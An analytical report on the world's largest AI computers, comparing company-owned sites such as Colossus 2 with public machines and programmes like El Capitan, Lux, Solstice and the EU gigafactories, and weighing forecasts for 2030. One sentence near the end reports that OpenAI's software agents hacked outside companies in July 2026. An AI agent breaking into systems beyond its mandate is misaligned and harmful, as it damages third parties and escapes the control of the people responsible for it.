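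Nobody keeps an official ranking of AI machines, so Pilz and colleagues compiled their own list. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (a GPU is a graphics processor), covering every 12-day window from January 2019 to the start of March 2025, and repeated the search country by country. They found more than 20,000 web pages and used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible machines, which they then checked by hand. They added machines from the TOP500, from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and from searches by two Chinese-language analysts. They did not publish their method for China, because Chinese websites have sometimes disappeared or begun to carry malware after public reports cited them.

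The searches found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, but the main findings use fewer. The shares by owner and country are based on 470 systems, including some from before 2019. The growth rates are based on only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

Coverage is 10–20% overall but varies widely by chip and company. Pilz and colleagues found 20–37% of the H100 chips Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). They found 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to hold, and none of Apple's. Nvidia's customers often announce their machines, while Google has little reason to describe computers it builds for itself. Governments are more open than companies, so the data probably overstate the public sector's share of AI computing.

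### From Summit to Colossus

The table gives the leading known machine at five dates, according to Pilz and colleagues. A machine's number of H100-equivalents is its peak 16-bit speed divided by that of one H100 chip.

| Date | Machine | Owner | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.46 | 3,492 | 13 | $200 million |
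| June 2021 | OceanLight | National centre, China | 5.95 | 6,008 | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14.4 | 14,566 | 40 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24.3 | 24,576 | 40 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 | 200,000 | 300 | $7 billion |

Governments owned the leading AI computer until at least June 2023, when it was still Frontier. Meta's machine was only 1.7 times as fast as Frontier, a speed that a government could have matched with its next purchase. Less than a year later, Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's machine.

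OceanLight's place in the table is debatable. Its processors can do 16-bit arithmetic but serve mainly as ordinary processors, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips. Without OceanLight, the table would contain only American machines.

Meta's place is also doubtful because Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, more than three times as many as Meta's machine. So companies may have overtaken governments earlier than the table shows, with Google in the lead.

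Companies' share of total computing performance in the data rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public sector's share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership or substantial government funding made up the rest. State-backed compute was therefore at most about a fifth of the total in 2025.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to funding. Once AI models became commercial products, better computers attracted investment that paid for still better ones, while government budgets for supercomputers grew slowly. Companies also need many large computers to serve their users, while a government usually builds a few for research.

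### The largest public machine

El Capitan was the fastest publicly owned AI machine that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. Its 16-bit performance was about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost $600 million, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, almost 12 times as much.

The government's El Capitan cost roughly $14,000 for each H100-equivalent, against $35,000 for Colossus. Some of this difference may not be real, because the figure for El Capitan is a contract price, while Pilz and colleagues estimated the cost of Colossus from chip prices, with allowances for servers, networking and a 15% discount. They think such estimates are usually within a factor of three of the true cost. But national laboratories do seem to get good prices. Oak Ridge reportedly paid little more than half the usual price for Summit's graphics processors.

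If a government could buy more machines at El Capitan's price, matching Colossus as it stood in March 2025 would cost about $2.7 billion. That is well below $7 billion, but almost twice the cost of Japan's K computer, the most expensive of the leading public machines whose costs are known.

A computer usually counts as near-frontier if it has at least a tenth of the leader's speed. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known AI training runs required. A computer at the cut-off could therefore have completed the largest run of its day in about the same time, but only if its owner had used it for nothing else. It would have had no capacity left for the experiments that come before the final run, or for serving users afterwards. El Capitan was above the cut-off in March 2025.

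### LineShine as an AI computer

LineShine looks much less impressive by this measure than by its 64-bit score. According to Dongarra, each of its 45,360 processors can perform up to 241.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the machine's 16-bit peak is

45,360 × 241.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, at about 989 trillion operations a second each. That is about 6% of Colossus's capacity in March 2025 and a quarter less than Frontier's, although LineShine scores 62% higher than Frontier on the HPL benchmark.

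When LineShine took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026, the largest AI computer was Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. LineShine had about 1% of that, the minimum to count as an AI supercomputer under Pilz and colleagues' definition. By its 8-bit rating of 40.2 × 10^18 operations a second, it would equal about 20,000 H100s, or nearly 2% of Colossus 2.

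### Shares by country

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the 16-bit computing performance in the data and China had about 15%, a ratio of about five to one. Pilz and colleagues also compared countries by the lowest precision each chip supports, down to 8 bits. On that basis, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The American total was nearly eight times China's (almost nine in the paper's text) and 17 times the EU's.

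Uneven coverage could change the ratio considerably. If the researchers had found 20% of American capacity but only 10% of China's, the true ratio at 16 bits would be 2.5 to one. If those shares were reversed, it would be ten to one. The United States leads in both cases. To check the Chinese data, Pilz and colleagues compared them with IDC's estimates of China's total 16-bit computing capacity. Their data covered 10–20% of that total in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as their coverage elsewhere.

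China's share appeared to reach about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back, but the researchers could not tell whether this was real or a result of thin data. Some Chinese owners also have a reason to hide machines, since Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

The American lead in AI has different origins from its lead in supercomputing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2019, so they had the data centres, customers and cash when demand for AI grew. Britain, Germany and Japan had public supercomputers but no companies like these. American developers also trained 18 of the 25 largest AI models known by early 2025. Pilz and colleagues expected the United States to keep its lead for at least six years, partly because it controls the design of the best chips and could block sales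 to a rival.

### How fast was the gap growing?

The performance of the leading AI machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for the leading company-owned machines and 1.9-fold for the leading public ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Pilz and colleagues contrast this with growth of 1.45-fold a year for the TOP500's first machine between 1994 and 2023, a figure from earlier research. That looks too low for the period, since a score that doubles every 16 months grows almost 1.7-fold a year. It is about right for the years they studied, since the leading HPL score rose about twelvefold between early 2019 and early 2025, or 1.5-fold a year. The performance of even the leading public AI computers grew faster than that, because chip designers were improving 16-bit arithmetic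 more quickly than 64-bit.

Small differences in annual growth soon add up. In March 2025 the best company machine was about 4.5 times as fast as the best public one. If both growth rates stayed the same for five years, the gap in March 2030 would be

4.5 × (2.7 ÷ 1.9)^5 ≈ 26.

The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates, whose 90% confidence intervals are 2.5 to 2.9 for companies and 1.6 to 2.2 for public machines. Combining the slowest company growth with the fastest public growth gives a gap of about 9, and the opposite combination gives 88.

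Pilz and colleagues also projected the growth of the leading AI computer, whoever owns it. If those trends continued, by June 2030 it would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and money could probably be found, but that power would become the main obstacle.

### Where the extrapolation has already failed

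The leading machine grew much faster than expected. The table compares the projection for June 2026 with Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 that month. Colossus 2's chips belong to xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX and appears as SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's data.

| | Projection for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 |
| AI chips | 300,000 | At least 440,000 |
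| Power (megawatts) | 600 | 946 |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35.8 billion |

The real difference in power is larger than it appears, because the 946 megawatts supply only the computing equipment, while the projection includes cooling. The difference in cost is less certain. Epoch AI's cost estimates for several sites all come to about $38 million a megawatt, whatever chips the sites use, so they are better evidence of a site's size than of what its owner paid. The estimates may also include the cost of buildings, which Pilz and colleagues put at about $10 billion a gigawatt and left out of their projection.

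Power supply has not yet stopped the largest AI computers from growing. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues knew of no campus above one gigawatt, and their projection reached that level in June 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed one gigawatt in October 2026. xAI got power quickly for Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

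The gap between company and public machines has widened faster than constant growth would imply. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If El Capitan is still the fastest public machine at 16 bits, the gap is about 33-fold, already larger than the 26-fold gap that constant growth would have produced in 2030.

Most of the error came from the public side. At the earlier growth rates, the company leader would have had about 1.14 million H100-equivalents by then and the public leader about 135,000. The actual company leader was 30% larger than projected, while El Capitan had only a third of the projected public figure. A constant annual rate describes public purchases badly because a government may buy one leading machine and then nothing larger for years. It can also underestimate public growth, since one public machine with 200,000 H100-equivalents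 would cut the gap to about sevenfold as soon as it opened.

The projection for 2028, which has the leading machine using 2 gigawatts that June, looks more accurate so far. The largest site now under construction, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so the leader in mid-2028 may be a site that nobody has started building.

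### The largest sites at the end of 2026

No government owns any of the five largest AI sites, and all five are in the United States. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. The table also includes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with data from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Owner | Known users | H100-equivalents | Computing power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
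| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Not listed | 81,000 | 170 |

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance, whereas Pilz and colleagues mostly used 16-bit performance. The change makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips because, like the H100, they are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

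A more important difference is that Epoch AI counts a group of buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, as one site whether or not a network joins them, while Pilz and colleagues required a single campus. An owner can also divide a site among several customers. Colossus 2 has at least three users, so the largest training run on it may use much less than 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

The order of the sites is also uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. Later that month, Colossus 2 was ahead again with 1,246. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the November gap between the two sites was smaller than that.

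Even so, the lead has clearly changed hands often. By Epoch AI's estimates, it passed from one site to another eight times between August 2024 and June 2026, with Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all holding it at some point. The TOP500 took more than 15 years to record its first eight changes of country. The record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, so a company that finished a new building could take the lead and lose it within a few months. The lead never left the United States, so these changes reflect competition among American companies and don't imply that any other country had a machine near the front.

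### Owners, hosts and users

Ownership of all AI chips is concentrated too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. No single site dominates the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that total in January, and Colossus 2 now has about a tenth of that amount.

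Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and TPUs make up three-quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. But none of the five largest sites is Google's, because the company spreads its chips over many campuses. It has reportedly trained at least one large model, Gemini 1.0, across several of them. A ranking of single machines therefore understates what Google can do, and may become less reliable for other developers as they learn to divide training among sites.

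Two leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic uses both Amazon's New Carlisle site and Colossus 2, whose owner also develops competing models. Frontier developers evidently do not need to own a leading machine, but a company that rents one depends on the owner to keep supplying it.

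A tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity is about 147,500 H100-equivalents. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with about 280,000, was the only site outside the United States already above that level in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. Malaysia has no machine near the top of the TOP500, and Epoch AI's data don't include the owner or user of the site's chips. Malaysia hosts a near-frontier AI site, but there is no evidence that its government or a Malaysian developer can use it.

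The largest Chinese site in the same data, owned by Alibaba, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2's present capacity. Huawei's Horinger site has 5%. Horinger also needs more electricity for the same performance. It provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with more than 1,200 at Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could make up some of the difference by using more sites. But with chips like those at Horinger, a Chinese machine as fast as Colossus 2 would need about 3.1 gigawatts, more than any site in the world now uses.

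## What AI computers are governments building?

Governments are paying for many AI computers, but the public machines now running are far smaller than companies' largest. The biggest plans, in the United States and the European Union, are for sites with about 100,000 chips each, and both rely on private investors.

A government can get an AI computer in four main ways. It can own and run the machine, as most countries near the top of the TOP500 do. It can share one with a company that pays part of the cost and takes part of the computing time. It can subsidise companies that own the machines, or commit to buying time on them. Or it can let foreign companies build and use machines on its territory. The choice largely determines whether the government could reserve the chips for months to train its own model.

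### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes its aim as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Burt (2026) puts the programme's size at $5 billion in the headline *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

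Much of the activity so far consists of research projects. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the Energy Department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, for which partners contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion. ExecutiveGov's *Argonne National Lab Partners With Riken, Fujitsu, NVIDIA* reports that an early round of $320 million included 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories. Darío Gil, who runs the department's Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research to the mission. Fitting AI into a science budget is apparently difficult even for the department that bought the three American exascale machines.

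#### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

Lux is the first new Genesis machine to open. The Department of Energy (2025) announced it under a "new public-private partnership model" and promised it for early 2026. It opened to users in mid-November, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. AMD supplies the chips and shares the cost. HPE built the machine and reportedly contributed $37 million in kind. AMD's announcement (2025) also named Oracle as a partner, but Lockwood noticed that references to the company disappeared in early 2026.

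The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs Lux for the government and reserves half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year for Genesis. (A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, which on Lux has eight AI chips.) The facility sells the other half to companies and public bodies, and AMD uses some of it for development and testing. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, a tenth of Lux's total for that period.

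The Genesis half of Lux is equivalent to about 200 nodes, or 1,600 chips, running all year. At 8-bit precision, the whole machine equals roughly 10,000 H100s, which is less than a quarter of El Capitan and 0.7% of Colossus 2, the largest company site. Lux adds useful capacity for scientists, but the government's share is too small to train a leading model.

Of the first projects on the Oak Ridge machine, one designs parts of a fusion power plant, another builds AI models for new materials, and a third predicts river flow weeks to years ahead. Discovery, a larger AMD machine in the same $1 billion deal, should follow in 2028. It will run conventional simulations as well as AI.

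#### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

Argonne's plans are much bigger but less certain. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Equinox with 10,000 and Solstice with 100,000. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, says that construction of Equinox would begin immediately. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reports that Equinox was due for delivery in the first half of 2026, and that the department did not give the project's cost or a date for Solstice.

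Accounts of Equinox's progress conflict. In May 2026 gentic.news described it as "being stood up now" in a report on a public talk by an Nvidia vice-president and the US energy secretary. But in late June Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both machines as "in the planning stages", though that page may have been out of date. Equinox also seems to be missing from the November TOP500. A machine with 10,000 Blackwell chips would probably have ranked high on that list, but Argonne could have chosen not to submit it.

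In July Argonne asked companies and universities how to build and pay for a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that it would have about 100,000 graphics processors, with Nvidia as the main partner. This is probably Solstice under another name, since the site, supplier and number of chips all match. Lockwood had earlier found it unclear who would pay for Solstice. Argonne now wants private investors to provide at least $6 billion in the first 18 months and hopes to avoid using much taxpayer money, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026).

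That is ten times what the government paid for El Capitan. Investors will want a return, and Argonne invited organisations both to fund the centre and to reserve capacity there. A machine built on these terms would be on government land, but paying customers could have priority access to many of its chips.

If Solstice existed today, it would be large enough to matter. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 17% of Colossus 2. But if the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, Solstice would have less than a tenth of it in about five months and about 3% in 18 months, the period that Argonne's $6 billion estimate covers.

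### Machines that governments own and run

The European Union's AI factories are the clearest continuation of public supercomputing. Each is a service built around a EuroHPC machine that offers researchers and small companies computing time, data and technical help. EuroHPC had chosen 19 by October 2025. Their largest machine, Germany's JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, which gives it 1.6% of Colossus 2's computing power.

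Other government machines are much smaller. EuroHPC and two German ministries are paying €55 million for HammerHAI, a new machine for Stuttgart. HPE, its builder, claims a peak of more than 15 exaflop/s for running AI models. If that is an 8-bit figure, HammerHAI would equal about 7,600 H100s. Vendors often quote such figures at 4 bits, though, and the equivalent would then be lower.

Britain's AI Research Resource also gives researchers time on public machines. Its main computer is Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. In 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. If Isambard-AI is the starting point, that would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

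Japan has a public AI machine and is developing a much larger one. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), lists 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips in ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025. RIKEN is designing Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, for about 2030 with Fujitsu, which will provide the conventional processors, and Nvidia, which will provide the accelerators. Japan is therefore giving up the all-Japanese processor design that put K and Fugaku in first place. RIKEN's target is about 300 exaflop/s at 8 bits, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, which would make FugakuNEXT about a tenth as fast as Colossus 2 is today.

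South Korea's HANGANG has 8,496 Nvidia chips and serves both simulation and AI. Smaller states are buying machines too. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence operates Alem.Cloud, which HPE built for public agencies, universities and local companies (HPE, 2025). The system scored 20.48 petaflop/s on the HPL benchmark.

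China's public machines are harder to count because so many kinds of state body own them. LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. The state-owned company China Mobile opened a centre in Hohhot in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips. It is rated at 6.7 exaflop/s at 16 bits, equivalent to only about 6,800 H100s because its chips are slower. Cities and provinces have paid for many smaller, scattered centres, which are a poor substitute for a single large machine when training a large model. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was idle.

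### Shared centres and subsidies

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be several times the size of its AI factories. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, for training very large models. In April it raised the number to as many as five, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. Companies would pay most of the cost and share the capacity with public users, so a gigafactory would resemble Solstice more than JUPITER. The main difference from Solstice is that the EU offered public money from the start.

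South Korea plans a similar center, the National AI Computing Center. In 2025, a group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology-services arm, bid to build it, and the government intended to hold a minority stake. The target was 15,000 chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. The government also spent about 1.46 trillion won in 2025 on some 13,000 chips, which it placed with Korean cloud companies. These chips were purely for AI and cost almost four times as much as HANGANG.

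India relies mainly on subsidies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), private cloud companies supply the machines and the government pays up to 40% of what approved users spend on them. The scheme had about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, more than JUPITER, but they belonged to several providers and were not one computer. The government allotted 4,096 of these chips, all H100s, to one start-up, Sarvam, to train Indian-language models.

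Japan has subsidized private AI computing alongside its public machines. In 2024 the economy ministry offered Sakura Internet up to ¥50.1 billion, about half the cost of a large purchase of AI chips. Such a subsidy is quicker to arrange than a public machine like FugakuNEXT, and the company bears some of the risk that the chips will become obsolete. However, once the company has met the conditions of the grant, it decides who can use most of the capacity.

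### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have the largest announced sites outside the United States, but foreign companies will use much of the capacity. Under the Stargate UAE plan of May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At Abilene's ratio of H100-equivalents to power, the full site would hold more than 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The UAE could host a near-frontier machine that an American company uses to train its own models.

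Saudi Arabia owns more of its project. Its sovereign wealth fund created Humain, which in May 2025 announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of data centres with Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. Later that year, Humain and xAI agreed to develop another 500-megawatt site for xAI to use. Both countries also depend on American export licences. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, equivalent to perhaps 90,000 H100s per company. That many chips would make a large national machine, but one that uses far less than a gigawatt.

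The table brings the main programmes together. A dash means that the figure is unpublished or uncertain.

| Programme | Arrangement | AI chips | Power (megawatts) | Public money | Private partner | Chip supplier | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (US) | Shared | 4,000+ | – | Part of a $1 billion deal | AMD, HPE | AMD | Open since November 2026 |
| Discovery (US) | State-run | – | – | Part of the same deal | AMD, HPE | AMD | Ordered, due 2028 |
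| Equinox (US) | Shared | 10,000 | – | – | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia | In planning, June 2026 |
| Solstice (US) | Shared | 100,000 | – | Little intended | Nvidia, others sought | Nvidia | Seeking investors, July 2026 |
| HammerHAI (Germany) | State-run | – | – | €55 million | HPE | Nvidia | Ordered |
| EU gigafactories | Shared | About 100,000 each | – | Part of a €20 billion fund | Groups of companies | – | Announced February 2025 |
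| Isambard-AI (UK) | State-run | 5,448 | About 5 | £225 million | HPE | Nvidia | Running since 2025 |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | State-run | 6,128 | – | – | HPE | Nvidia | Running since January 2025 |
| FugakuNEXT (Japan) | State-run | – | About 40 | About ¥110 billion | Fujitsu, Nvidia | Fujitsu, Nvidia | In development, due about 2030 |
| HANGANG (South Korea) | State-run | 8,496 | – | 382.5 billion won | HPE | Nvidia | Running since November 2026 |
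| National AI Computing Center (South Korea) | Shared | 50,000 by 2030 | – | Minority stake | Samsung SDS group | – | Bid received 2025, opening planned for 2028 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised | About 38,000 | – | 104 billion rupees, including other work | Several cloud companies | Mostly Nvidia | Running, figures for late 2025 |
| LineShine (China) | State-run | 45,360 | 42 | Reportedly none | – | Chinese, maker undisclosed | Running since June 2026 |
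| Stargate UAE | Foreign-operated | – | 1,000 | – | G42, OpenAI, Oracle | Nvidia | First 200 megawatts due 2026 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | State-owned company, partly for foreign users | 18,000 at first | Up to 500 | Sovereign wealth fund | xAI at one site | Mainly Nvidia | Announced May 2025 |

Every state-run machine in the table whose speed is known has less than 2% of Colossus 2's capacity. The only planned projects that would exceed a tenth of its current capacity are Solstice, the gigafactories and Stargate UAE, and all of them need private money or foreign users.

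### What have public machines trained?

A large language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting numbers called parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

BLOOM, completed in July 2022, was the first very large open model from a public machine. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the project behind it, which the company Hugging Face organised. The French government's Jean Zay supercomputer, near Paris, trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months. The model had 176 billion parameters and learned from 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so its training took

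6 × 176 × 10^9 × 366 × 10^9 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations.

This was slightly more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about a sixth of what Google used for PaLM, one of the largest company models of 2022. A public laboratory could still come fairly close to the frontier with a few hundred chips.

Apertus, released in September 2025, is a more recent attempt. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its technical report says training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and used up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 Nvidia chips. The developers published the model and what others need to reproduce its training data, which excludes websites whose owners had objected to their content being used for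 training.

Apertus used 17 times as much training computation as BLOOM but was further behind the largest company models of its time. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, is about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 74 times the Apertus figure and the largest published estimate for a company model.

| Model | Year | Where trained | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training operations | Grok 4's multiple |
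|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1,300 |
| Fugaku-LLM | 2024 | Fugaku, Japan | 13 | 0.38 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 17,000 |
| TeleChat2-115B | 2024 | China Telecom | 115 | 10 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 72 |
| ALIA-40B | 2025 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 | 9.4 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 220 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 | 15 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 74 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | xAI, US | – | – | About 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

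The figures for Fugaku-LLM, TeleChat2 and ALIA come from the six-operations rule. China Telecom is a borderline case because it is state-controlled but runs its own computers. If it counts, the largest public run in the table is Chinese and used Chinese chips. Fugaku-LLM is last even though Fugaku had recently been the world's fastest supercomputer. Its developers used 13,824 of the machine's processors, which Fujitsu had designed for scientific simulation.

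Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in early 2026, but it uses only about a tenth of them for each token, so training it took much less computation than training Apertus. Argonne offers researchers its own model, AuroraGPT, alongside open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to 01net's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*. The best-known work on training trillion-parameter models with Frontier, by Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge in 2023, measured how fast it could train them and did not train one to completion, although TechRadar credits Frontier with training models of that size.

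Computation explains only part of the gap in quality. DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, a figure that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Apertus took about 6 million on similar chips, but it did not compete with leading American models as V3 did when it appeared in December 2024. DeepSeek's design was more efficient because each token used only a small part of the model, and the company had used further computation on experiments and earlier models. Switzerland had enough chips for a training run the size of V3's, but lacked some of the experience and preparatory research.

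A training run the size of Grok 4's would take all of Alps almost five years at the efficiency that Apertus achieved, about 31% of peak. Solstice would need about two and a half months at the same efficiency, if its investors and other users gave up the entire machine.

### Research, languages or the frontier?

Solstice and the EU gigafactories are the public programmes most clearly aimed at the largest models. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* lists training frontier and reasoning models for open science among the intended uses of Equinox and Solstice. But "open science" may mean specialised models for chemistry or physics, which need not compete with ChatGPT. Argonne also wants a group of universities and medical centres to share its new centre, and the others would have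 no access in any month when one team used all 100,000 chips.

Lux, Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0 and the AI factories exist mainly to give researchers access to computing. Their owners judge them by how many projects they support, so they have a reason to divide the chips among many users. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) describes an American Science Cloud that will link several laboratories' facilities and make them easier to use. This will help a chemist who needs 100 chips for a week but do little for a developer who needs all the chips at once.

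Most of the large general models trained on public machines were built for local languages. Companies that sell mainly in English have little reason to collect Kazakh or Romansh text, and a government can make a real difference in such languages with a few thousand chips. HPE says that Alem.Cloud supports Kazakh language models and that LUMI, in Finland, is used to train models in European languages. South Korea's government is more ambitious. It has lent chips to companies competing to build national models, and wants those models to perform nearly as well as the best foreign ones.

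In the companies' announcements, "sovereign AI" usually means control over data. HPE promotes HammerHAI as an alternative to commercial clouds for users who worry about where their data go. HPE also applies the term to a machine in Canada owned by the telecommunications company TELUS, so it does not require state ownership. It does not require independence from foreign suppliers either. The centre in Stuttgart can keep a German manufacturer's data on its own premises, but the chips and much of the software come from Nvidia.

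## Will AI compute follow the supercomputer pattern?

Three forecasts for 2030 are worth testing. In a state-led future, governments take a leading role in frontier AI because it has become a matter of national security. In a many-machines future, many states own AI computers that do useful work, but few or no public machines come near the frontier. In a company-led future, a few companies in the United States and China still have AI computers more powerful than any public machine.

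The many-machines and company-led forecasts can both come true. A country could run a capable machine for its universities while Google or xAI builds one fifty times as large, so supporters of the two forecasts disagree mainly about whether the smaller machine is worth having. The state-led forecast conflicts with the other two only if governments build their own leading machines rather than buy a share of the companies' machines.

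### The case for each forecast

Governments have paid for computers that the market would not supply, and weapons laboratories housed eight of the 12 American machines that led the TOP500. If AI models come to matter as much for cyberattacks or weapon design, a government may not want a company to decide who can use them. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* gives an older precedent. During the First World War, the United States needed a substitute for imported saltpetre, an ingredient of explosives. It could not get Germany's efficient process, so it began building a dam at Muscle Shoals to power one that used far more electricity. Henry Ford bid for the factories and a lease on the dam in 1921, but Congress turned him down. The Tennessee Valley Authority later extended public control over hydroelectric power.

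Kim expects calls for public intervention to grow if AI companies neglect their ethical commitments. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to take over the companies. This is a policy recommendation, so it is weak evidence of what governments will do.

The American government responded to one security incident within three months, but it obtained a promise from developers rather than building a public machine. After OpenAI's software agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, President Trump brought the leading developers to the White House, where they agreed to admit outside evaluators, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes the agreement, signed on 29 September, as voluntary and nonbinding.

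The many-machines forecast depends on a modest computer being good enough. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that each extra dollar of computing improves a model by less, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones. If that is right, a state with a hundredth of a company's computing power could get far more than a hundredth of the benefit.

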